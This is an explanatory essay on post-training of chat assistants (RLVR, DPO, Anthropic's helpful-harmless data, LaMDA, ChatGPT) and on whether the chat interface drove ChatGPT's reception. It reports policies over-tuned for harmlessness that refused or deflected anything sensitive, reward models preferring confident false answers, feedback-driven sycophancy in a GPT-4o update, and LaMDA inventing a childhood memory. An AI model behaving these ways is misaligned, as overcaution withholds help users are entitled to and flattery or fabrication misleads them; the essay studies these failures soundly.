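A program can check whether the answer arrives at 408. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as replacing the learned reward model with a fixed, rule-based program. Such a reward takes little compute and doesn't favor flattery. But it covers only what the program tests, so an explanation that reaches 408 by a wrong method would pass.

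The ban on talking down to the child is a rule because someone has stated in advance what the answer should be like, but a person or a model still has to decide whether a given sentence is condescending. Some rules, such as the word limit, can become checks because a program can count words.

If two answers both reach 408, stay under the limit and avoid condescension, the parent may still find one much clearer. Nobody wrote down what makes it clearer, and perhaps nobody could, but the parent's preference captures the difference. Preferences also capture things nobody would put in a rule, such as a liking for longer answers or for being agreed with.

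### Recent published recipes

The largest companies don't publish their full training recipes, so the best information comes from open models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle releases the weights, data and code for its models.

Ai2 trained its OLMo 2 models with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) credits the approach to Tülu 3, an earlier Ai2 project. The DPO stage uses preference data, and in Tülu 3 most of this data came from GPT-4o. It rated several answers to each prompt for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and its ratings determined which answers were labeled chosen and which rejected.

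*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) kept the same three stages but changed where the preferences come from. Its pairs are based on Delta Learning, a method that takes one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model and treats the stronger model's answer as the chosen one, so nobody has to compare the two. This relies on the developers' belief that one model is generally better than the other, but the stronger model's answer will sometimes be worse for a particular prompt.

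Developers' preferences also shape the data. For OLMo 3 Instruct, the version meant for ordinary chat, Ettinger and colleagues adjusted the lengths of the paired answers to encourage short replies, even though raters usually prefer long ones. They also added pairs from multi-turn conversations.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the make-up of the Instruct data, which has about 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and 150,000 pairs for DPO. About 30,000 of the pairs use WildChat, which contains real people's conversations with a chatbot. Those users influenced what the model was trained on, but they didn't choose between the answers in each pair.

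The last stage uses rewards for mathematics, code and exact instructions, and also covers general chat, where no program can determine which answer is right. *WildTrace* (2026) gives settings for a rerun of the recipe on the 7-billion-weight model. In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy generates eight answers to each prompt, and the software compares each answer's reward with the group average, so it needs no value function. If two answers are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25. The correct answers then have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, before any rescaling. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

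Post-training took about 9 of the 56 days that Ai2 spent on the first 32-billion-weight reasoning model, OLMo 3 Think. That is a much larger share than the 2 percent of computation that InstructGPT needed, although the 9 days include repeated runs with different settings. Ettinger and colleagues report that every stage improved the model, so in their experience DPO still helped after fine-tuning on answers.

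Some training doesn't require preference data. Ai2 also trained a series called RL-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without demonstrations or preference pairs, on mathematics, code, exact instructions and a general mixture. The order of the stages varies too. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), the open model Apertus 1.5 8B went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning first, then DPO, and then a final alignment stage.

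## Collecting preferences in conversation

InstructGPT's raters judged answers to single prompts, most of which other people had written. In a chat, a good reply also depends on the earlier messages. The same training formulas still apply, with x now standing for the whole conversation so far and y for the assistant's next message.

When a rater picks one of two replies and the conversation continues from it, her choice also affects what she will judge next. She has to choose before she knows where either reply leads. Suppose she asks for help planning a trip to Rome, and one reply lists ten sights while the other asks how long she has and whether she is bringing children. The questions might lead to a much better plan two messages later, but she is comparing them with a list she can already use. OpenAI (2022) said in its launch post for ChatGPT that the model usually guessed what an ambiguous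 request meant, though ideally it would ask. The post gives no cause, but judging one turn at a time may have contributed.

### Chatting with a 52-billion-weight model

Anthropic collected the data for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* from conversations between crowdworkers and language models. A crowdworker typed a message asking for help with any task that needs only text, such as editing a document or talking through a decision. The screen showed two replies, sometimes from the same model and sometimes from different ones. The crowdworker chose the more helpful and honest reply and continued the conversation from it. Each conversation produced about four comparisons.

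Anthropic's researchers thought human feedback would be most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to turn into rules. They wanted a familiar task, so they chose conversation. They mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" meant. Workers also indicated how strongly they preferred a reply, but the researchers used this only to discard the weakest preferences and treated the rest alike.

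Nearly all the replies came from models with 52 billion weights, in three batches.

| Where the replies came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A model tuned to act as if its prompt began with sample conversations with a good assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model, with a reward model picking the best of (usually) 16 replies | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with RLHF and replaced about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

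The reward models predicted the workers' choices slightly more accurately on the first exchange, and their accuracy barely changed after that, even in long conversations.

### Choosing the more harmful reply

For the harmfulness comparisons, workers tried to make the model behave badly, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the worse of the two replies. Training treated the other reply as better. Because each conversation continued from the worse reply, workers could see how far they could lead the model.

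Helpfulness and harmlessness sometimes conflicted. For example, a reply that gives useful advice on robbing a bank is both helpful and harmful. A reward model trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. Training on a mixture of both solved most of this problem, especially for larger reward models.

The policies had more trouble. Earlier in the project, many of them gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Anthropic's researchers concluded that they had over-optimized the policies for harmlessness and under-optimized them for helpfulness. To score well on a harmful request, a model only has to recognize it and write something like "I can't answer that." Being helpful takes far more skill, so the policies had nearly reached the top of the harmlessness scores in the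 data but could still become much more helpful.

The way workers chose replies added to this problem. After the first turn, every conversation in the harmfulness data had followed the worse reply, so the data gave the model few examples of sophisticated answers to harmful requests. The researchers wanted a model that would explain what was wrong with the request and perhaps talk the person out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator". They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and recommended that others have workers choose the best reply instead. In early versions of the experiment, however, some workers found it confusing to provoke the model while also picking its least harmful reply, and they made mistakes.

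### Retraining every week

Anthropic's researchers wanted to keep the reward model up to date with the policy's changing answers. For about five weeks, they had workers compare answers from their best policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and then a new policy. Reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, so they offered workers several versions of the model at once to keep the data diverse.

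As the replies improved, the choices became harder to predict. The final reward model was right on 74 percent of comparisons from the first batch, 70 percent from the second and 67 percent from the weekly models.

To check that the weekly data were better and not just more plentiful, the researchers trained two policies with the same settings. One used 44,000 comparisons from the first batch, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three batches. Workers clearly preferred the second policy. But its data also included the best-of-16 replies, so weekly retraining may not explain the whole gain. The researchers also think their workers probably got better at the job during the project, which would make later comparisons more useful regardless of which model wrote the replies.

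### The comparison with professional writers

Anthropic's researchers also compared their model with human writers. They asked freelance writers on Upwork with successful past work and good reviews to write near-ideal conversations between a person and an assistant. They then removed the assistant's last message from each conversation and had the model write 17 replies in its place. To avoid favoring the model, they used the reply with the median reward score. Crowdworkers preferred the model's reply to the writer's about 57 percent of the time. The paper's more detailed account puts the figure at 56 percent, and at 51 percent for a model trained only to be helpful.

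The researchers warn that this result may not carry over to real tasks. Many of the writers' prompts were "softball questions", such as a request to hear all about fracking, and few were requests of much practical use. The researchers expect that the model still falls well short of a capable human assistant over chat. The choice of judges also favoured the model, because they were Anthropic's own crowdworkers, whose choices had trained it, while the writers had no comparable feedback on what those workers liked.

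Some of the model's replies contained mistakes that a judge would probably not notice. When someone asked where the word "gaol" comes from, the model gave a confident history with small errors in the Old French and Latin. The researchers say most readers would need a reference book to spot them. When errors are this subtle, judges comparing replies stop penalising them.

Workers missed easier errors too. They had been told that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should be very suspicious of any web link, yet they often preferred replies with broken links. The reward model could also favor false answers. In one test, the researchers wrote two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. One was an admission of not knowing. The other was long and fluent but gave the total number of electors as 270 instead of 538. The reward model scored the second much higher. It had been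 trained only on answers written by models, so it may have scored these poorly because people wrote them, but a preference for confident detail would have the same effect.

### LaMDA's yes-or-no labels

For LaMDA, a family of chat models Google described in January 2022, crowdworkers labelled each reply on its own instead of comparing two. According to the instructions in *LaMDA* (2022), they judged whether a reply was sensible, specific and interesting. If someone says "I love tennis", a reply about not being able to get enough of Roger Federer is specific, while "That's nice" is not. Workers who were unsure had to choose the lower mark. The Decoder reports that the datasets contained 6,400 dialogues with these labels, nearly 8,000 with labels for safety and 4,000 in which workers looked facts up in an outside source.

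According to Google Research's *LaMDA* (2022), LaMDA wrote several candidate replies. The software filtered them, ranked those that remained by predicted quality, and sent the top one. Google also used the trained classifiers to filter the data that LaMDA learned to write from, but it did not use reinforcement learning.

Separate labels show what was wrong with a reply, which a comparison doesn't. But one worker's labels can't rank two replies that both pass. If two replies about tennis are sensible, specific and interesting, they get the same marks even if everyone would prefer one of them.

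The choice of labels matters too. Anthropic's paper prints some of LaMDA's replies beside those of Anthropic's model. When asked whether it had ever bullied anyone, LaMDA described telling a girl in first grade that her hair looked like a scouring pad. Anthropic's model said it was just an AI assistant and could not bully anyone. Google's quality labels would tend to reward a made-up childhood memory because it is specific and interesting, but Anthropic's instructions described a reply about the assistant's pets and its son Cody as dishonest. The labels may not be the main cause of the difference, though, since LaMDA's pretraining data included 1.12 billion dialogues.

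### How OpenAI trained ChatGPT

To train ChatGPT, OpenAI first had people it calls AI trainers write conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. The trainers could see suggestions from a model as they wrote. OpenAI mixed these conversations with its InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue, and fine-tuned a model from the GPT-3.5 series on the combined data.

Besides saving time, the suggestions may have made the answers easier for the model to fit. Schulman told Patel that a model has trouble fitting even very good answers if people wrote them from scratch, because it may not be able to produce such answers itself. He said that anyone trying to recreate ChatGPT without reinforcement learning would want several rounds in which people edit the model's own output.

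To train the reward model, OpenAI took conversations between trainers and the chatbot and picked one of the chatbot's messages at random. The chatbot wrote several alternatives to that message, and trainers ranked them. OpenAI then trained the policy with PPO and repeated the process several times.

At Anthropic, the worker's choice determined how the conversation continued, whereas OpenAI's trainers ranked replies after the conversation had ended, so their preferences could not make it better or worse. This avoids the trouble Anthropic had with conversations that got worse as they went on. But a trainer who ranks replies in someone else's conversation has to guess what that person wanted, and OpenAI did not say whether trainers ranked replies in their own conversations. It also did not report how many trainers or comparisons it used, or how often the trainers agreed.

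OpenAI did report one effect of their taste. ChatGPT was often too wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

### Was chat a clearer task for raters?

Schulman also told Patel that chat made the raters' task easier to understand. Before chat, they had to judge how well a model completed a text "in a nice or helpful way", which he called poorly defined for both the model and the rater. With chat, people already had "an intuitive sense of what a helpful robot should be like". He believes the clearer task gave the model a more coherent personality.

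Some of InstructGPT's prompts were confusing. About 16 percent of the reward model's training prompts were texts for the language model to continue. One example prompt in the paper by Ouyang and colleagues repeats "I like to play Call of Duty" on four lines. A rater can't tell whether the customer wanted the line repeated again, a different hobby or a comment on the game. In a chat window, the same words would be a remark to an assistant, so the rater would have a better idea of how it should respond.

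Raters could understand most of the prompts. OpenAI's contractors marked the intent as unclear for 7.9 percent of the test prompts and the same share of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous. In a survey, all 19 contractors who replied agreed that the instructions made it clear what they had to do. That question was about the instructions in general, so the contractors may still have had trouble with particular prompts.

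OpenAI was also using the idea of a helper before ChatGPT. The instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluation told raters to settle borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather get from "a customer assistant who is trying to help you". Raters can apply this test to a single prompt without any chat, so the role of assistant may explain more of the clarity than the conversation does. LaMDA also supports this. Its workers judged conversations too, but the quality labels measured whether the model was interesting company more than whether it was useful, and Schulman described LaMDA as more of a model for fun than one that could help him with his code.

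Anthropic's experience gives Schulman some support. Its researchers chose dialogue for much the same reason, gave workers a lot of freedom, and still collected data that trained a useful assistant. But they had to correct the workers' idea of a helpful robot. The longer instructions explained that the assistant had no internet access and could not look something up or ask a colleague. In one example, a user asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs, and the assistant quotes $317. A worker relying on intuition might well choose this answer, because a robot in a film could find the price. The instructions called it a terrible response because the model had no way to look up the price.

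The best test would be to have the same raters judge the same requests twice, once as text to complete and once as messages to an assistant, and compare how often they agreed with each other in each format. Neither company reported doing this. Schulman's claim is plausible for prompts where a reader can't tell who is speaking to whom, but these were less common than he implies, and clear instructions may have helped with many of them.

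### Who the raters are

Ouyang and colleagues hired their contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Most of Anthropic's data came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and the rest from workers it hired through Upwork.

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the main group | About 40 | About 30 |
| How researchers chose them | A screening test | Spot checks of their conversations |
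| Nationality or location | In a survey with 19 replies, 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American | Mechanical Turk workers were in the US |
| At least a college degree, among those surveyed | 89% | 71% |

OpenAI's screening test measured how often candidates agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a loose cutoff of 75 percent for each. The researchers also graded answers that candidates wrote to delicate prompts. OpenAI wanted to find people who would notice harmful content, but the test also favoured people who shared the researchers' judgement.

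Anthropic did not use agreement to choose workers. Its researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also be good judges, so they looked at a sample of each worker's writing. They tried workers from outside the US and thought the quality was considerably lower, but they did not study this systematically. Anthropic had hoped for the "wisdom of the crowd", but when the researchers made their selection, roughly 20 people had produced about 80 percent of the data. None of the 28 regular workers who answered its survey was over 54.

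Anthropic's researchers say they tried to pay everyone significantly above California's minimum wage. They paid Mechanical Turk workers by the task, raised the rate when a slow model made tasks take longer, and gave bonuses to people who ran into technical problems. Upwork workers could be paid by the hour. Paying by the task affected the data because it encouraged shorter conversations, and Mechanical Turk workers supplied 80 to 85 percent of the regular group's comparisons in a typical week.

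OpenAI did not publish what it paid contractors for their work on InstructGPT. Of the 19 contractors who answered its survey, 17 agreed that the pay was fair and two were neutral. More than half of the contractors did not answer, and unhappy contractors may have been less likely to reply.

### How often raters agree

OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other on 72.6 percent of comparisons. Contractors in a second group, who had not taken the screening test or produced any training data, agreed 77.3 percent of the time, so the test was not necessary for that level of agreement. Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers only about 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

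The two agreement figures measure different things, so Anthropic's lower one doesn't by itself show that its workers were careless or that chat is harder to judge than single prompts. OpenAI compared people who had all read a stranger's prompt. Anthropic compared workers, who had written the requests and knew what they wanted, with researchers, who read the requests later and had to guess. This difference may explain some of the disagreement. Anthropic's researchers also suspected that their sample of about 320 comparisons was unusually difficult, although they had already thrown out the weakest preferences, which should have raised agreement.

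The largest reward model matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the workers did, even though it was trained on the workers' choices. This could be because training on many people's choices averages out some of their individual mistakes.

Low agreement doesn't always mean bad data. Anthropic had workers review each other's conversations and found that people who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. Keeping only the highest-scoring workers would have removed some of the most demanding conversations.

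Both companies' surveys were anonymous, so nobody can tell whether the Filipino contractors preferred different answers from the American ones. PRISM, the dataset with the question about South Africa's president, was built to allow this kind of comparison by linking each preference to a person's country and stated values. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, first answered questions about their background and what they wanted from a language model, then chatted with some of 21 models and scored the replies. But that is only 20 people per country on average, too few to represent most of the countries. Because participants scored only their own conversations, PRISM also has no agreement rate to compare with InstructGPT's.

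### Buttons and public votes

Once an assistant is public, its users can supply judgements for free. OpenAI said it released ChatGPT partly to get users' feedback. It asked them to report bad answers through the interface, and ran a contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits. Chat assistants now commonly have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. Judgements also come from public voting sites such as LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where a visitor types a message, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for neither. The site then reveals the names and uses the votes to rank the models.

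| | What a judgement measures | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Paid comparison | Which reply a hired rater prefers, under the developer's instructions | People outside the hiring pool, and usually anyone who needs the answer |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Whether a user liked one reply to their own request | Users who press nothing, and the reply they might have preferred |
| LMArena vote | Which of two replies a visitor prefers, by any standard | People who don't visit, and requests too private for a public site |

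Paid raters have time, and a developer can instruct them to check facts or to put honesty before charm, though they don't always do it. But they seldom face the consequences of the answers they rate.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons can reach people whom paid comparisons miss, because a user who presses one may well need the answer. But the few users who press them may differ from the rest. Suppose 900 users are fairly satisfied and 100 are annoyed, and that 2 percent of the satisfied users press thumbs-up while 10 percent of the annoyed users press thumbs-down. The developer receives 18 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, so more than a third of the feedback is negative although only a tenth of the users were annoyed. The feedback could also be too positive if delighted users press the buttons most.

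A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is also an absolute rating, like LaMDA's labels, so it reflects each user's standards as well as the quality of the reply. Users usually give it right after reading, before they find out whether the advice worked, so it measures whether the reply pleased them. Training on that is risky, as OpenAI found with a 2025 update to GPT-4o.

LMArena's visitors compare answers, so it matters less how generously each person tends to rate. They also don't know which company made each model, so the company's reputation can't easily sway them. But nobody tells them what to value or checks that they know the answer to their own question. People who enjoy testing chatbots are probably overrepresented, and someone with a worrying medical result has good reason not to type it into a site that may share conversations. A model trained on these votes learns the voters' tastes as well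 as their judgement, including the apparent taste for toxic answers that Ivison and colleagues encountered in Chatbot Arena's data.

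## Whether the interface or the model changed public opinion of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 so quietly that many of its own employees didn't notice. According to an account that the programmer Willison (2023) quotes on his blog, staff bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president tweeted that it had reached a million users within five days.

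In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, an MIT Technology Review article, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who had worked on the chatbot. All four were surprised by its reception. One of them, Leike, said he would love to know what was driving it, and added, "honestly, we don't understand."

A common explanation gives the credit to the chat window. The argument goes like this:

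1. Developers had been able to use similar models for months.
2. ChatGPT was not much more capable than those models.
3. The public's estimate of AI rose sharply after the release.
4. So the interface, which was new, caused the rise.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if everything before it is true, because OpenAI changed other things at the same time. The claims about the models and the public also need some correction.

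### What developers already had

Leike told Heaven that the same basic models had been available for almost a year through OpenAI's API, which lets a developer's software send text to a model and receive text back. OpenAI had not marketed any of the earlier versions to the public.

The phrase "the same basic models" covers several models that were not identical. Heaven describes InstructGPT as a version of GPT-3.5, while Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had tuned GPT-3. Schulman told Patel that GPT-3.5 finished training at the beginning of 2022. He also mentioned another instruction-following model, trained with reinforcement learning and much closer to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released only "a little before ChatGPT".

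Developers had most of a year with the older models but much less time with the model closest to ChatGPT. The lack of public excitement during 2022 is good evidence that the older models would not become famous through an API. It is weaker evidence about that later model, since someone might have built a popular chat service on it with another six months.

### How much the model had changed

Leike said that ChatGPT was "not a fundamentally more capable model" than its predecessors. Schulman agreed that scores on standard benchmarks did not differ substantially, though neither gave figures. But Liam Fedus, another OpenAI scientist, told Heaven that the team had added conversational data to the training and that this had "a big positive impact".

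These statements are compatible if the benchmarks didn't measure what the conversational data improved. A typical benchmark gives the model complete, carefully worded questions, one at a time. It doesn't test whether the model can work out what a vague request means, or whether it says that it can't send an email. According to Leike, the model was supposed to learn from the dialogue training to ask about unclear requests, say that it was an AI system, and not claim abilities it lacked. Schulman found that the chat models were easier to use and had "much more sensible behavior" about their own limits.

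Patel asked Schulman whether an outsider could have made ChatGPT from the models OpenAI already offered. Schulman thought that putting a chat wrapper on the other instruction-following model would have got "decently close". That model was good at writing and poetry, but it was less accurate than ChatGPT about facts and about its own limits.

This is the most useful evidence on how much the chat interface alone would have added, because Schulman knew both models well. But it is an offhand judgement from 2024, and it concerns the product's quality rather than the public's reaction. People might have liked a chatbot that invented more facts just as much, or they might have dismissed it within a week.

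OpenAI's staff also had a reason to think of the models as similar, since the similarity helped justify releasing ChatGPT. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, told Heaven that the team had not seen ChatGPT as a completely new risk, since GPT-3.5 was already in use. Schulman said their limited checks before launch suggested that ChatGPT was "a bit more factual and safe" than other models. So the evidence supports a small change in what the model could do and a larger change in how it behaved by default.

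### Did the public's estimate of AI rise sharply?

ChatGPT gained a million users in five days, which shows that people were curious but not what they believed before or after trying it. Heaven notes that many users may have been looking to test the model's limits and find its flaws. Someone who signs up to catch its mistakes may well leave with a lower opinion of AI.

A survey comparing opinion before and after ChatGPT's release has to cover AI in general, because nobody could have an opinion of ChatGPT before it existed. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports one such survey, which aimed for about 1,100 US adults in each round. In 2021 and 2023, researchers asked how much existing AIs had various mental abilities, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). In 2023 they also asked a separate group about large language models.

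| Ability | AI in general, 2021 | AI in general, 2023 | Large language models, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking analytically | 62.7 | 67.1 | 57.7 |
| Being rational | 51.4 | 53.8 | 48.0 |
| Experiencing emotions | 34.3 | 36.8 | 32.7 |
| Having feelings | 33.7 | 36.5 | 31.9 |

All four ratings of AI in general showed small but statistically significant rises. The rating for analytical thinking rose by 4.4 points, about a sixth of the standard deviation of individual answers, which was about 26 points judging by the survey's margins of error. The share of people who thought some existing AI was sentient did not change significantly, and was 18.8 percent in 2023.

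An average can hide large changes in a small group. If a tenth of the public had tried ChatGPT and raised their rating by 44 points, while everyone else's rating stayed the same, the average would also have risen by 4.4. Asking the same people twice would have shown whether this happened, but the researchers deliberately recruited new people each time.

The low ratings for language models are hard to interpret. The survey defined AIs as intelligent entities that might exist now or in the future, and gave virtual copies of human brains as an example. It defined language models as algorithms that can recognise, summarise and generate text, which sounds much less impressive. Someone who admired ChatGPT may not have known that it was a language model.

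Jones and Skiena (2024), in *Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence*, asked Americans about a computer system that could perform any intellectual task a human can. In 2023, people agreed more strongly than in 2021 that someone could build such a system, and disagreed more strongly that it should have the same rights as a human being.

Some of this change may come from differences in who answered the surveys. *What does the American public really think of AI?* (2024), an article from the researchers' university, explains that they surveyed nearly 500 people through Google Surveys in March 2021. After that service closed, they surveyed another group of nearly 500 in April 2023 through Prolific, where people sign up to take part in research. People who do online studies may follow technology more closely than people who come across a survey on a website.

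About two years also passed between the rounds of each survey. By April 2023 OpenAI had released GPT-4, and prominent academics and executives had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. Either could have made AI seem more powerful to people who had never used a chatbot. The surveys support a modest but not a sharp rise in the public's estimate of AI, and ChatGPT probably explains some of that rise.

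### Price, news and screenshots

ChatGPT was free, and people could use it from a web page without writing code. This alone could explain much of why more people used ChatGPT than the earlier models, whatever the page looked like.

News coverage also reached people who had never used ChatGPT. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an analysis of headlines in major newspapers, which found more coverage of AI after the launch and more negative coverage, driven by the regional press. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) found that people tweeted more about AI after ChatGPT came out, but sentiment changed abruptly only in tweets related to cryptocurrency.

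The chat interface may have helped ChatGPT spread on social media. Schulman remembered his Twitter feed filling up with screenshots of ChatGPT in the days after the release. A screenshot of a chat is easy to understand because it shows what someone asked and what the model replied. People may have shared screenshots for that reason, or because the service was new and free, which would be a separate cause from the interface. The available evidence doesn't show how much each reason mattered.

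### Four things people mean by "the interface"

The chat window combined several features, and each one depended partly on software and partly on how OpenAI had trained the model.

| Feature | What the software and service provided | What training provided |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-taking | Markers for each speaker, and a stop at the end of a reply | A model that answers the user and then ends its turn |
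| Follow-up questions | Earlier messages sent along with each new one | A model that uses those messages |
| Ease of access | A free web page | Less need for a skilful prompt |
| A single named speaker | One reply at a time, from "ChatGPT" | A consistent manner and a standard way of describing itself |

Suppose a tenant asks for a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler, and then wants it shorter and less angry. In a chat she can just type that. If the interface handled each request separately, she would have to paste in the letter and explain what she wanted. Schulman told Heaven that users "can get to what they want by going back and forth". This probably helped people who had never learned to write prompts.

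Clarifying questions from the model are a less likely explanation, since ChatGPT seldom asked them.

Ease of access has little to do with conversation, since a free web page that took single requests would have been just as easy to reach. Someone who says the interface changed public opinion because anyone could use it is therefore making a claim about distribution.

The single speaker seems to be the feature most likely to affect what people believe about the model, and OpenAI thought of the product in those terms. In an interview with the investment firm a16z, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said people could work with the model "as if it was a companion, a partner, or a co-worker". The interviewer remarked that nobody has an API as a co-worker. Training also helped create this speaker. According to Leike, the phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI" became typical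 of ChatGPT because raters ranked it highly, and nobody had explicitly put it in.

Chat windows also existed before ChatGPT. Fedus told Heaven he knew the odds were against ChatGPT because so many people had tried to make a general-purpose chatbot. Those earlier chatbots took turns and often had names, but they did not cause the same excitement. Neither did OpenAI's better models while they were available only to developers.

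One would expect this pattern if the public needed both a good enough model and an easy way to talk to it. Asking which of the two mattered more would then make no sense, because removing either would have removed most of the effect. The pattern doesn't prove this, because the earlier chatbots also differed from ChatGPT in price and publicity.

### A chatbot against a dashboard

Experiments can hold some of these things constant. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) had 20 people answer questions about a simulated factory, sometimes using a dashboard of charts and tables and sometimes using a chatbot. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could search the same data and calculate with it.

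Each person did four tasks. With each interface, they first looked up information and later made a decision, such as which cutting machine would save the most money if it switched itself off when idle. The researchers measured accuracy, time and mental workload for each task, then asked which interface people found more useful and which gave them more confidence.

| | Chatbot | Dashboard | Both or equal |
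|---|---|---|---|
| More useful | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| More confidence in the interface | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Would use when speed matters | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Would use when they need a direct answer | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| Would use when they need confidence | 0 | 18 | 2 |

The participants found the chatbot more useful but had no more confidence in it. In interviews, several said that the dashboard let them see the numbers behind an answer. When they doubted an answer, some asked again to see whether it would change. Others relied on the chatbot's answers to finish the task while still doubting them.

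Figliè and colleagues compared the interfaces on four tasks, and the chatbot made people clearly more accurate on only one, the task about idle machines. This result could easily be luck, because if there were no real difference on any task, there would still be about a 19 percent chance that at least one comparison would pass the usual 5 percent test. People took 41 percent less time with the chatbot on one of the lookup tasks and 46 percent less on the idle machines task, with no clear difference on the other two. Workload was lower with the chatbot on all four tasks, but clearly so on only one.

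Only ten people used each interface on each task, so the study could have missed quite large differences. Eighteen of the 20 participants had a background in computer science, so they may have been unusually aware of a chatbot's weaknesses. One of the researchers holds a senior position at the company that makes the dashboard, and another built the chatbot.

The larger difficulty for the argument about ChatGPT is that the dashboard had no language model. The data and tasks were the same, but dashboard users had to find and compare the numbers themselves, while the chatbot did this for its users. Participants therefore got both a different interface and a different amount of help. A comparison between chat and web search has a similar problem. A search engine returns pages that other people wrote, while the chatbot writes an answer, so any difference in accuracy or confidence could come from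 the content rather than the interface.

Earlier work suggests that a chat format alone does not make a program pleasant to use. Figliè and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Nguyen, Sidorova and Torres, in which a chatbot required more mental effort than a menu and left users less satisfied. They suspect that the chatbot used older technology, in which case this is another example of a chat window not helping much without a good model. They also cite a 2024 study by Spatola, in which chatbots that gave direct answers made people rely on them more, especially under time pressure. This seems to conflict with the caution of participants in Figliè and colleagues' own dashboard study, but those participants said what they would do, while Spatola measured what people did.

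### One answer against ten

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, changed the display but kept the model the same. A chat window normally shows one answer, although the model could have written many others. The researchers thought that seeing only one answer might make people imagine a confident expert, and that showing several at once would remind them that the software draws each answer from a range of possibilities.

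Nineteen people from a university, nearly all graduate students, each considered one question. Half first read one answer by GPT-4, then ten answers to the same question, and then another ten in which the software marked similar sentences in colour. The others saw the sets of ten first. After each display, all participants completed questionnaires about workload, trust and how human the system seemed.

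The display had no significant effect on any of the three. A study this small would probably detect only a large effect, and the participants already had little tendency to see machines as human, so there was less room to reduce it. The researchers did not measure whether people's beliefs became more accurate.

Judging by their comments afterwards, participants drew opposite conclusions from the same display. One saw answers that disagreed and decided the model had "no idea what it's talking about". Another thought a variety of answers showed how much the model knew. Some found variation more human, since a person who answers the same question ten times will also word the answer differently. When all ten answers agreed, several participants trusted the model more.

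Agreement among answers can be misleading, as an example from Swoopes and colleagues shows. In one of their questions, Keira and Clarissa have brothers and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest child in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. The task is to say who has an elder brother, and the correct answer is Clarissa. Of the ten answers printed, seven begin by naming Keira, though some of these later contradict themselves, and she is also the choice in an eighth. A reader who went with the majority would be wrong, and might be more confident than someone who had seen a single answer.

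### What follows for ChatGPT's release

These experiments make it plausible that people can value the convenience of chatting with a model without becoming more confident in its answers. They offer little support for the idea that a chat window by itself raises people's estimate of what a model can do. They also can't reproduce the conditions of 2022, when the technology was new to most people. Figliè and colleagues ran their sessions in 2025, when most students had probably used a chatbot many times.

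A direct test would have randomly assigned people free access to one of four versions of the service. Half would have used an older instruction-following model and half the model trained for dialogue. Within each half, some would have had a chat window and others a box for single requests. Everyone would have rated the abilities of AI before and after using the service.

Suppose that with the older model, ratings rose by 2 points in the box and 5 in the chat window, and that with the newer model, they rose by 5 in the box and 12 in the chat window. The chat window would then add 3 points with the older model and 7 with the newer one. The interface would have no single true effect, because its effect would depend on the model.

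The public got only the newer model in the chat window, and compared it with whatever they had heard about AI before. Schulman's remark about a chat wrapper is a guess about one of the combinations of model and interface that the public never got. More than the interface had changed, since OpenAI's own staff describe a model that behaved differently. But the model alone is unlikely to have been responsible, because developers had used fairly similar ones without much public interest. It is unknown how much each contributed to the modest rise in the public's estimate of AI.

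### Alternatives to the chat window

Figliè and colleagues expect the best design for factories to combine a chatbot with a dashboard. One participant wanted both. Another said a dashboard is better when you don't yet know what to ask, because looking over the data can suggest a question, and a chatbot is better once you have one. A combined system could answer the question about idle machines and show the cost for each machine beside the answer, so the user can check it without starting again.

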